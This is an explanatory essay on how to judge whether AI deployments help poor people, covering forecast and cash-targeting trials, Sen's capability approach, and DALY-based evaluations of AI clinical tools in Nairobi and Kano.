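Farmers in Telangana must choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. It usually starts in early or mid-June, but the date varies widely, and a three-week delay cuts cotton yields by 5 to 9 percent. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast about 40 days ahead would help. The World Bank describes this forecast as AI-generated, but Burlig and colleagues describe a statistical method that looks for tipping points in climate data from the preceding months. Their trial is thus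 evidence about good forecasts in general more than about AI.

A 2022 trial randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a monsoon forecast, 50 to receive an offer of insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to receive nothing. The forecast correctly predicted that the monsoon would arrive at about the average time. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain, and they planted 22 percent less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Farmers who had expected late rain planted 21 percent more and spent 31 percent more on seed, labour and other inputs. Floods in July then destroyed many crops, and the trial found no detectable increase in farm profits in any group.

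After the harvest, food consumption over 30 days was nevertheless $0.87 per person higher in the forecast villages than the $13.22 in the comparison villages, a difference of 7 percent. The p-value for this result is 0.04 on its own, but it rises to 0.249 after Burlig and colleagues correct for testing five outcomes, so the evidence is weak. Other consumption, excluding medical costs, was $0.52 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Together, these give a rise of $0.35 on a total of $23.15, or about 1.5 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast may have improved diets, but the trial doesn't show that it raised total consumption.

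Burlig and colleagues also combined consumption, assets, livestock and savings into one index, which rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The World Bank points out that this is more than half the benefit of a large irrigation scheme. But *The value of forecasts* (2025), an earlier version of the forecast paper, acknowledges that the irrigation study used a different index.

Public claims about the trial have been much stronger. The World Bank gave a figure of "as much as" $560 in net savings, which Telangana Today's headline, *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026), presented as a saving for every farmer. Net savings in the trial, meaning savings minus debts, rose by $184 on average, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The University of Chicago, where several of the researchers work, says its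 research found that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes. If this refers to the Telangana trial, the paper does not report such a result.

Forecasts are still probably worth their cost. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reviews four other randomized trials that estimated farmers' profits or cost savings, and reports gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, the lowest of which is still many times the cost of a text message.

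In 2025 the Indian government texted AI forecasts of when the monsoon would reach each area to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, not including Telangana. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers produced the forecasts by blending two AI weather models. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized trial that the non-profit and its partners ran among 2,058 of the recipients in the state of Odisha. It compared farmers who received a voice call as well as a text with farmers who received only the text. Both groups received the forecast, and the planned outcomes included planting decisions and harvests but not consumption. The trial can therefore show whether the calls help, but not whether AI forecasts leave families with more to eat.

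### Finding poor households from phone records

AI can also affect consumption by determining who receives cash. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send emergency aid quickly and without face-to-face contact, but it had no comprehensive register of poor households. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* describes how researchers used survey data to train a model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The model then scored mobile subscribers across the country, and the government sent money to the phones of those it ranked poorest. According to the World Bank, this method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by where they lived.

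Researchers in Bangladesh tested the method against a stronger alternative. The government and GiveDirectly planned to give $300 each to the poorest 22,000 or so of 106,000 households. The researchers first surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households in detail to find out which were actually poor. They then compared the proxy means test, which predicts poverty from a household's possessions, with a machine-learning model that predicts it from more than 1,500 measures of phone use.

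The World Bank reports that the phone model identified 32 percent of the poor households, compared with 52 percent for the proxy means test and 21 percent for random choice. Because there were as many grants as poor households, 68 percent of the money would have gone to households that were not poor under the phone model. Phone use was not closely related to poverty there, and 6 percent of households could not be matched to any phone records. Only 45 percent of households thought the phone method was fair.

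GiveDirectly describes the phone method more favorably, saying it "matched" survey methods at lower cost. It was less accurate than the proxy means test, but the cost difference matters because a proxy means test requires a visit to every household, which uses up money that could have gone to the poor. Suppose there are 100,000 households, and checking one costs $10 with a visit and $1 with phone records. With a total budget of $1.5 million, visits leave $500,000 for grants, of which 52 percent, or $260,000, reaches the poor. Phone records leave $1.4 million, of which 32 percent, or $448,000, reaches them. Even random choice, with no checking, would get $315,000 to the poor. With a budget of $10 million, visits would get more to the poor than phone records, $4.7 million compared with $3.2 million.

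These costs are invented, but the pattern matches the researchers' own findings. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) used data from Bangladesh and Togo and found that proxy means tests were the most accurate method, but phone records were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to check. They estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. Phone records suited Togo's emergency because there was no register and no time to visit households.

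### What household consumption leaves out

Surveys usually record a household's total consumption, not how much each member consumes. If a family of four uses $12 worth of goods a day, statisticians assign $3 to each person and count nobody as poor. But if the husband consumes $5, the wife $3 and each child $2, both children are below the poverty line. An AI adviser that helps the husband earn more from cotton could raise the household's total consumption without changing what the children eat.

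Household consumption can miss deprived individuals. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle (2019) found that about three-quarters of the underweight women and undernourished children in 30 sub-Saharan African countries did not live in the poorest fifth of households. Unequal sharing within households is only one possible reason, since disease and dirty water also cause malnutrition in better-off homes. Researchers can avoid this problem by weighing and measuring each child, but they are then judging the deployment by health instead of consumption.

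Consumption figures also leave out most public services. If a government clinic starts using AI to screen patients for free, their measured consumption stays the same even if the screening saves their sight. Medical spending can also make a family look better off when it is worse off. A family that pays $100 to treat a preventable infection is recorded as consuming $100 more than an otherwise identical healthy family. Burlig and colleagues excluded medical costs from their consumption figures, as many poverty researchers do. This avoids counting illness as a benefit, but it also leaves out the care that families were able to buy.

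The same difficulty arises with free digital services, which include many AI chatbots. Suppose a farmer who pays an agronomist $2 a month for advice switches to a free chatbot that gives equally good advice, and spends the $2 on meat. The family now has both the advice and the meat, but its measured consumption is unchanged. If the farmer had never paid for advice, the chatbot would show up in measured consumption only through its effects, such as a better harvest.

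Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking how much money people would accept to give it up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) did this in the United States, where the typical Facebook user in 2016 wanted about $48 to go without it for a month. The method works less well for comparing benefits to rich and poor people. A pregnant woman living on $2.50 a day might accept a few dollars to give up a chatbot that warns her of danger signs, because she needs the money. An American might want hundreds of dollars to give up the same chatbot, even though it may protect the poorer woman far more because she has no doctor nearby.

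## Capabilities: what people are able to do and be

How much a health chatbot benefits a pregnant woman depends on what she can do with it. Her household's consumption and the payment she would accept to give up the chatbot are poor guides to that. In his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen argued that people who care about equality should look directly at "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, eat enough and take part in the life of the community. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) turned the idea into a formal model. By this standard, an AI deployment benefits people when it widens what they are really free to do and be.

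### Why resources and satisfaction fall short

Sen criticised the philosopher John Rawls for measuring how well off people are by their "primary goods", the things any rational person presumably wants, including rights, liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Sen objected that people need different amounts of these goods to live equally well. A man who cannot walk may have the same income and rights as his neighbours and still be unable to get to work. Rawls's rule for sharing out primary goods favours whoever has the fewest, so it gives this man nothing extra for his disability. Rawls defended leaving such cases aside on the grounds that they arouse pity and can distract moral judgement. Sen replied that health, climate, working conditions and even body size also change what people need.

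A poverty line of $3 a day has the same weakness, because it assumes that $3 goes equally far for everyone. Wiebke Kuklys (2005) estimated that in Britain about 23 percent of people in families with a disabled member had incomes below the poverty line. The figure rose to 47 percent when Kuklys allowed for the extra money these families needed to live as well as others. This supports Sen's point that people with equal incomes can have very unequal lives. But Kuklys's method also suggests that we may only need to adjust income for such differences in need.

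Satisfaction, which economists call utility, seems to avoid the problem, since it depends on what goods do for people. Sen tested it on a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose a government has $9 a day to divide between them and wants the largest possible total of satisfaction, which rises with the logarithm of income. The total is largest when an extra cent would add equally to both people's satisfaction. If the disabled man receives *a* and the pleasure-wizard receives *b*, this means

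1/(2*a*) = 1/*b*,

so *b* = 2*a*. The pleasure-wizard gets $6 and the disabled man gets $3. An evaluator who uses the same logarithmic curve for everyone avoids this result only by ignoring the disability.

A government that instead tried to make everyone equally satisfied would give the disabled man more only if he was unhappy. If he had a cheerful nature, expected little from life, or believed that God would reward him after death, he could be as content as anyone and so have no claim to help, even if he could not leave his house. Most people would still think he should have a wheelchair. The reason cannot be that he lacks income or contentment, so Sen concluded that it must be what he is unable to do.

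In later work Sen gave more attention to poor people who learn to want little because they can expect little, a pattern known as adaptive preference. Surveys show that the poor are less satisfied with their lives than the rich, so people don't adapt completely, and what they say about their satisfaction is still informative. This is consistent with Sen's argument, because he objected only to judging a life by satisfaction alone.

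These arguments show only that resources and satisfaction leave something out. Sen acknowledged that a reader could accept this and still deny that capabilities are what is missing.

### Fasting and starving

An evaluator could measure functionings, the things a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or getting to work. Measuring only functionings would be convenient because they are easier to observe than freedoms.

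Sen goes further because fasting differs from starving. A woman who fasts for her religion and a woman who starves in a famine may be equally undernourished, so their functioning is the same in this respect. But the woman who is fasting could eat. She has the capability to be well nourished, meaning the real freedom to achieve that functioning whether or not she chooses it. The essay *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes a passage in which Sen adds that people can also "muff" a real opportunity, or give it up for another goal.

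The same difference arises with AI. Suppose two pupils never open the tutoring chatbot their school provides, one because she prefers to study with her sister and the other because there is no electricity at home to charge a phone. Their usage logs are identical, but only the second pupil has a problem the school should solve.

Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, recommend recording both the options a person had and the one she took. In their example, someone stays in Poland instead of going to Florida, and we need to know whether she could not afford the trip, could not get a visa or did not want to go. This seems right for adults. For small children the outcome matters more than the options, so a clinic should be judged on whether two-year-olds are vaccinated rather than on whether they could have been.

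### Sen's formal model

Sen's model describes how having a good contributes to the life a person can lead. Crocker's *Functioning and Capability* notes that Sen often used the example of a bicycle. The bicycle is a good, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. Getting to work quickly is a functioning, which the owner achieves only if she can ride and there is a usable road.

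In symbols, *xᵢ* is the bundle of goods that person *i* has, and the function *c* turns goods into their characteristics. The function *fᵢ* is the person's way of using those characteristics, which she chooses from the set *Fᵢ* of all the ways open to her. The result is a list of functionings:

bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

She could have used the same goods differently, and she could have had other goods. If *Xᵢ* is the set of all bundles she could have, her capability set is

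Qᵢ = {bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) for some fᵢ in Fᵢ and some xᵢ in Xᵢ}.

The capability set thus contains every combination of functionings she can achieve. The function *c* is the same for everyone, because a bicycle offers the same transport whoever owns it. People differ in *Fᵢ*, the ways they can use it. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) divides the conversion factors that determine *Fᵢ* into personal ones such as reading skills, social ones such as discrimination, and environmental ones such as climate. A bicycle is much more useful to someone in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than to someone in a desert.

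Comparing two people's capability sets is hard unless one set contains everything in the other. Suppose one woman could be healthy but not literate, and another could be literate but not healthy. To say who is better off, someone has to decide how much health and literacy matter, and the model doesn't include those weights. One shortcut is to value each set by the option the person likes best, but by that measure, the woman who is fasting loses nothing if someone takes away the food she has chosen not to eat.

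Capability and satisfaction can also move in opposite directions. A woman who learns from a chatbot that her dizzy spells may be dangerous gains more control over her health, but she may well worry more.

### One chatbot and two women

Suppose a charity offers the same free chatbot to two pregnant women, Sunita and Rekha, in a village in northern Bihar, India. The chatbot answers written questions about pregnancy in Hindi. Sunita reads Hindi and has her own smartphone. Rekha cannot read, mainly speaks Maithili, and shares a basic phone with her husband. Her family doesn't let her go to the clinic alone.

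The women are invented, but such differences are common. In India's national health survey of 2019–21, 54 percent of women aged 15 to 49 had a mobile phone that they used themselves. Only 42 percent could go alone to the market, to a health facility and to places outside their village.

Suppose both women develop severe headaches and blurred vision, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The two relevant functionings are knowing that these are danger signs and receiving treatment in time. We write these as a pair, with 1 for achieved and 0 for not achieved, so a woman who knows the signs but gets no treatment is at (1, 0). For simplicity, we assume nobody seeks treatment without knowing the signs.

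| What is available | Sunita's capability set | Rekha's capability set |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Written chatbot in Hindi | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| The same, plus a telephone voice service in Maithili | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| The same, plus a health worker who goes to the clinic with her | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) |

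The charity could report offering the chatbot to two women, but at first the offer widens only Sunita's options. Rekha's phone cannot run the chatbot, and she could not read the answers if it did. A voice service removes both obstacles and the language barrier. Rekha can then learn that she is in danger and tell her husband, but whether she reaches a doctor still depends on him. The last row assumes that her family would let her travel with a health worker. Sunita's capability set would be just as large if she decided to ignore the chatbot.

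Comparing the women requires no weights, because Sunita's set contains everything in Rekha's at every stage. Both sets can change. For example, if the monsoon floods the road to the clinic, (1, 1) is removed from both until the water goes down.

Someone else in Rekha's home might read the chatbot's answers to her. Basu and López-Calva describe a model that treats illiteracy as a partial deprivation when another member of the household can read. This is reasonable for advice about diet, but it works less well for questions about contraception or violence if the only reader in the house is her husband and she wants to keep those questions from him.

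Tracing the factors also shows where money would help. Making the chatbot's medical answers more accurate would not help Rekha, but a voice service would help her somewhat. A health worker with a smartphone might help her most, since in one visit they could read and translate for her and be an acceptable companion for the journey.

### Language as a barrier to using AI

AI models learn a language mostly from text in it, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little text online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this scarcity reduces the use of AI. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, sorted countries by how much digital text exists in each one's dominant language, then compared the share of working-age people who use AI, based on Microsoft's estimates for 147 economies.

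In 2025 the share of people using AI was 9.9 percent in countries whose dominant language has little text and 21.3 percent elsewhere. Much of this gap reflects poverty. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, Misra and colleagues estimated that without the language barrier, use in the first group would rise by about a fifth, from about 10 percent to 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this increase runs from 4 to 38 percent, and two of the four statistical methods they tried could not quite rule out no increase. Language probably matters, but it explains only a small part of the difference between the two groups of countries.

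Comparing whole countries may also miss many people whose languages have little text. The study classes Chad and Mali among countries with plentiful text, presumably because of French, which most people there don't speak. It puts India in the middle group because of Hindi, so the classification doesn't account for Rekha's language, Maithili. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger effects when they classified countries in other ways. They also acknowledge that low literacy can keep people from using AI even where the official language has plenty of text. For the same reason, translating the chatbot's written answers into Maithili would not be enough for Rekha.

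### Which capabilities should count

Almost anything a person might do can be a capability, including becoming a hitman, as Ratti and Graves point out. An evaluator therefore needs a way to decide which capabilities matter.

Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten:

1. Living a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity, including freedom of movement and safety from violence.
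4. Using the senses, imagination and thought, with the education this requires.
5. Emotional attachment to other people and things.
6. Practical reason, or forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
7. Affiliation, or living with others and being treated with respect.
8. Living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's political and material environment, including the right to vote, own property and seek work.

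Nussbaum thinks that human dignity requires all ten capabilities, and that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each. In her view, more of one cannot make up for too little of another. If the chatbot improved Rekha's health but let her husband read messages about his violence, Nussbaum would not treat the better health as compensation for the greater danger. Ratti and Graves point out that the thresholds are unclear, so it is hard to say when a deployment has met them.

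Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities. In *Equality of What?* he accepted that the weights on different capabilities depend on the society. In a later article, *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he argues that the right list depends on its purpose, and that people should settle it through public discussion instead of taking it from a theorist. For example, a study of hunger will reasonably cover different capabilities from a study of political freedom.

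If researchers leave the list of capabilities open, a company can run its chatbot for a year, see which capability improved, and announce that this was the one that mattered. Nussbaum's list makes that harder, but a list written by outsiders may leave out what the villagers care about. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2003) proposed a middle course, in which researchers publish their list, explain how they chose it, and draw up an ideal version before cutting it down to what they can measure. If they also do this before the deployment begins, nobody can choose which capabilities count after seeing the results.

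Asking people directly what they value is useful, though their answers may not fit the theory. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark drew on a survey of how ordinary South Africans think of a good life. Their answers overlapped with happiness and with resources, and Clark concluded that Sen had separated these too sharply from functionings.

### Can anyone observe a freedom?

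The economist Robert Sugden, reviewing Sen's work in 1993, doubted that anyone could put it into practice. He argued that there are many functionings, that reasonable people disagree about the good life, and that nobody had solved the problem of valuing sets of options. It is also much harder for a survey to record whether a woman could have gone to a clinic than whether she went.

For basic capabilities, a group's outcomes are often enough to show what its members are able to do. Hardly any woman chooses to die in childbirth, so if many women in a district die that way, they must lack the capability to avoid it. Researchers can also remove one obstacle and watch what people do. If free transport to the clinic doubles women's visits in a randomized trial, distance or cost must have been holding many of them back. If visits stay the same, the women may not want to go, or another obstacle may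 remain, such as a husband's refusal.

Basu and López-Calva add that economists use the concepts of utility and liberty without a complete formal account of either. That fairly answers anyone who demands mathematical precision, but it doesn't make capabilities easier to measure. Sugden's doubt is much more serious for play or affiliation than for surviving childbirth, because people differ far more in how much play or affiliation they want.

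### Is the approach paternalistic?

Sen often describes capabilities in terms of lives that people "have reason to value". Sugden (2006) objected that this lets somebody else overrule what a person wants. If Rekha would rather use an AI service for film songs than for health advice, an evaluator who counts only health overrules her preference. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin preferred to equalise resources and leave people responsible for their own plans, which Basu and López-Calva describe as a way to remove the paternalism.

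Defenders reply that a capability is an option, and nobody has to take it. Rekha can have access to health advice and still listen to songs all day. But money spent on one option can't be spent on another, so whoever sets the budget still chooses for her. Cash would leave more of that choice to her, but it would not quickly buy her the ability to read, and she might not control how her household spends it.

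The strength of this objection depends on what is on the list. It is a strong objection to an official deciding how much play a villager needs. Nearly all women want to be able to survive pregnancy, so the objection is very weak when applied to that goal.

### Could resources do the same work?

In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that a resource standard can allow for different needs. Its supporters can count schools, safe roads and legal rights as resources alongside income, and ask whether institutions suit the whole range of people who live under them. They could say that Rekha lacks schooling, a phone of her own and freedom of movement, and that the charity should not have designed its service for people like Sunita. They would then recommend the same voice service and health worker.

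A defender of capabilities can answer that we know which resources Rekha needs only because we have looked at what she cannot do. If so, we are judging her situation by her capabilities, and resources are the means to improve them. Pogge's best reply concerns people whose bodies or minds need much more than others' to achieve the same functionings. He argued that to compensate them under a capability standard, a government has to rank their natural endowments as inferior, which is insulting. A resource standard avoids this because it lets a government recognize that people differ without ranking their endowments.

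This is a real drawback, and a reason for officials to be careful about how they describe the people they help. But the alternative may leave someone without the extra help she needs. Pogge's broad resource standard and Sen's capabilities will usually lead to the same verdict on an AI deployment. Both differ sharply from counting how many people received an app.

### Applying the approach to AI

Ratti and Graves want people who audit AI to use capabilities instead of abstract principles such as autonomy and justice, which developers struggle to apply day to day. For a medical tool, the auditor would identify the central capability the tool is supposed to widen, then look for the conversion factors that this depends on. The charity's chatbot would fail such an audit for women like Rekha, however accurate its answers were. A good test of the method would be whether auditors who use it catch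 problems that others miss.

*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) separates judging what a system is for from changing how it works. An ethicist does not need to examine a pregnancy chatbot's software to judge whether the chatbot serves goals that its users have reason to value, but checking whether the training data include enough Maithili requires someone who understands how developers built it. Ratti's example of judging what AI is for is a 2019 United Nations roadmap, which assessed AI against existing development goals and human rights.

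The UNDP makes the fullest official use of the approach in its *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled *A matter of choice*. It defines the goal of development as people living lives "they value and have reason to value", and asks which choices would make AI serve that goal. It recommends that AI complement workers, that innovators aim for social as well as private value, and that governments invest in education and health.

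The UNDP strongly prefers AI that helps people with their work to AI that replaces them. It gives the example of radiologists. A 2016 prediction was that AI would make them unnecessary within a decade, but demand for them has grown, partly because reading images is only one of their tasks. A focus on capabilities doesn't by itself justify this preference. In a district with no radiologist, there is nobody for the software to help, and a patient's capability to be healthy may depend on a machine doing the whole job.

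Some of the report's findings concern conversion factors. For instance, ChatGPT's answers are culturally closer to those of people in the most developed countries, so its advice may suit a mother in Oslo better than one in Bihar. Other findings come from a survey covering 21 countries, in which about a fifth of respondents had recently used AI for education, health or work. Outside the most developed countries, about two-thirds expected to do so within a year. These expectations are not evidence of a new capability, because someone like Rekha could expect to use AI and be disappointed.

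The UNDP tracks progress with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per person. In 2025 the UNDP projected that the index's rise for 2024 would be the smallest in 35 years of records, leaving aside the falls during the pandemic. The gap between the countries at the top and the bottom had also widened for four years. But the index does not measure freedom directly, because long lives and years of schooling are achievements and income is a resource.

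## Health and education as measurable objectives

Most researchers who test AI in poor countries measure functionings, such as surviving an illness or passing a test, rather than freedom. To compare programmes, they usually convert health results into disability-adjusted life years and learning results into standard deviations. Both units rest on assumptions that can make a deployment look more or less beneficial than it is.

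### Disability-adjusted life years

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life. It combines early death and illness in one number:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with illness × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Two years with an illness weighted 0.5 therefore count as one DALY.

Suppose a man with untreated high blood pressure has a stroke at 55. He lives for five years partly paralysed, with a disability weight of 0.3, and dies at 60, when people of his age can expect to live another 25 years. His loss is 25 + 5 × 0.3 = 26.5 DALYs. Suppose instead that an AI assistant prompts a nurse to treat his blood pressure, which delays both the stroke and his death by ten years. He dies at 70, when people can expect to live another 17 years, so his loss is 17 + 5 × 0.3 = 18.5 DALYs, and the assistant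 has averted 8 DALYs.

A throat infection that lasts a week and has a disability weight of 0.05 causes only about 0.001 DALYs. A baby's death causes more than 80, about as many as 80,000 such infections. A tool that saves one baby can therefore avert more DALYs than a tool that shortens thousands of minor illnesses.

The disability weights in DALYs (disability-adjusted life years) come from surveys. Joshua Salomon and colleagues (2012) described pairs of people with different health problems to respondents in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and asked which of the two was healthier. The years of life lost also depend on which life expectancy is used. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, uses the same long life expectancy for every country. If evaluators use each country's own figure instead, the death of a 30-year-old woman counts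 for less in Nigeria than in Japan. This may be a realistic forecast of how long the Nigerian woman would have lived, but it also makes saving her look less worthwhile because her country is poor.

More troublingly, DALYs give less value to extending the life of someone who is already disabled. Giving ten more years to someone whose condition has a weight of 0.3 averts 10 − 3 = 7 DALYs, compared with 10 for someone in full health. Economists including Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson (1997) objected to setting health priorities this way. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting every year of life saved as a full year, regardless of the person's health.

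### Clinical errors in Nairobi

According to J-PAL's *AI for social good*, more than 8 million people in low- and middle-income countries die each year from conditions that doctors can treat, and 60 percent of these deaths result from poor care. An AI system that catches clinicians' mistakes could avert many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

The best-studied system of this kind is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree. AI Consult runs inside the electronic patient record and sends what the officer types to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one means it has advice, and a red one warns of a possible serious mistake. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before going on,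 but still makes every decision.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared visits to officers with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. OpenAI paid for the study and employed several of the researchers. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which officers had the tool, and marked any important errors.

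Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. That is a useful improvement, but nearly half of visits still had an important treatment error.

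The improvement also took work by Penda's managers. In the first month, officers often left the problems behind red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could easily have been chance. Managers then coached the officers and showed them how their response to warnings compared with their colleagues'. A clinic that installed the software without this effort might well see little change.

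The doctors on the panel often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs who read the same notes scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether there had been an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it can't explain the result. A bigger worry is that the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. If two officers both listen to a child's chest but only one records it, a doctor who sees only the notes may conclude that the one who recorded it gave better care.

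Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40 percent answered. Among those who did, 3.8 percent of the patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3 percent), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

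The study showed fewer errors but did not show better health. Many people took it as stronger evidence than that. Devex, a news site for the aid sector, has written that the error figures felt like a turning point to a field that had waited years for evidence of AI's effect on health outcomes.

### Patients' health in Nairobi

A larger research team then ran a randomized trial at Penda with patients' health as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. The team assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

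Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 patients without it (2.0 percent). The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics and officers. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw an officer without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not find a reliable effect in either direction.

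In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore suggests that a large short-term benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. A small benefit could still be worthwhile because the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000. At the best estimate, each failure avoided would cost $8, before counting software development and coaching. Patients in the AI group also spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, which is more than the model cost to run.

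The notes improved again. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were considerably more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Both studies tested the same software in the same chain of clinics, and both found better records but no clear gain in health.

Several factors may explain this result. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, and 98 percent of patients in this trial had no treatment failure even without AI. Penda already audits its clinics closely, so there may have been less to improve than at a typical public clinic. Officers also often did not take the advice. Experts judged 92 percent of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about a fifth. Today's models are much better than GPT-4o, but they will not help much if officers ignore them.

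Fourteen days is also too short to capture some health benefits. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with prompting her to find a baby's heart murmur that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the diagnosis, the baby might have seemed well two weeks later and become dangerously ill after a year or two. Treating one such case could avert dozens of DALYs, but the trial's main outcome would not have counted that benefit.

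If AI Consult often helped in this way, though, officers who used it in the trial should have made more diagnoses of conditions that cause harm slowly. But they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5 percent for officers without the tool, a difference that could be chance. Njeri's patient may have benefited greatly, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

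Deaths and hospital admissions are the outcomes that matter most, but they were rare, affecting 0.3 percent of patients with the tool and 0.4 percent without it. A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated that more than 100,000 patients would be needed, and they decided not to extend the existing trial.

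### What doctors in Kano saw

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in the Nigerian city of Kano, suggests another reason why better notes may not mean better health. Community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after an AI model commented on it. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then compared the plans from before and after the AI's advice without being told which was which. For ethical reasons, nobody used the AI's advice in treatment, so the study tested the quality of the plans and could not have shown an effect on health.

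Health workers said in 95 percent of cases that the tool had helped them give better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. But the doctors who had seen the patients found an error in 64 percent of the original plans and in about 63 percent of the revised ones.

Three academic doctors then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, whom Abaluck and colleagues had picked because the plans looked especially harmful or had changed a lot. The academics judged that the AI's advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had treated these patients saw a reduction of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had suggested more treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating doctors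 may have known better which patients would keep taking their tablets.

The treating doctors also estimated how much healthy life the patient would have lost under each plan compared with the doctor's own plan. The average loss under the original plans was 1,018 hours, or 42 days. The AI's advice reduced this by 147 hours, about 6 days, but the true effect could be anything from 35 days saved to 23 days lost. These DALYs are the doctors' predictions and were not observed in patients.

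After the AI's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without catching more of the patients who had these conditions. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring them closer to the doctor's plan. This weakens the common assurance that AI advice is safe because a human makes the final decision. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poor countries.

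That conclusion seems reasonable for the system tested, but a trial of one prototype in two clinics is too limited to judge the whole technology. The evidence from Kano matters more for interpreting other studies, because someone who reads only the notes may see a large improvement that a doctor who has met the patient does not.

### How little research measures health

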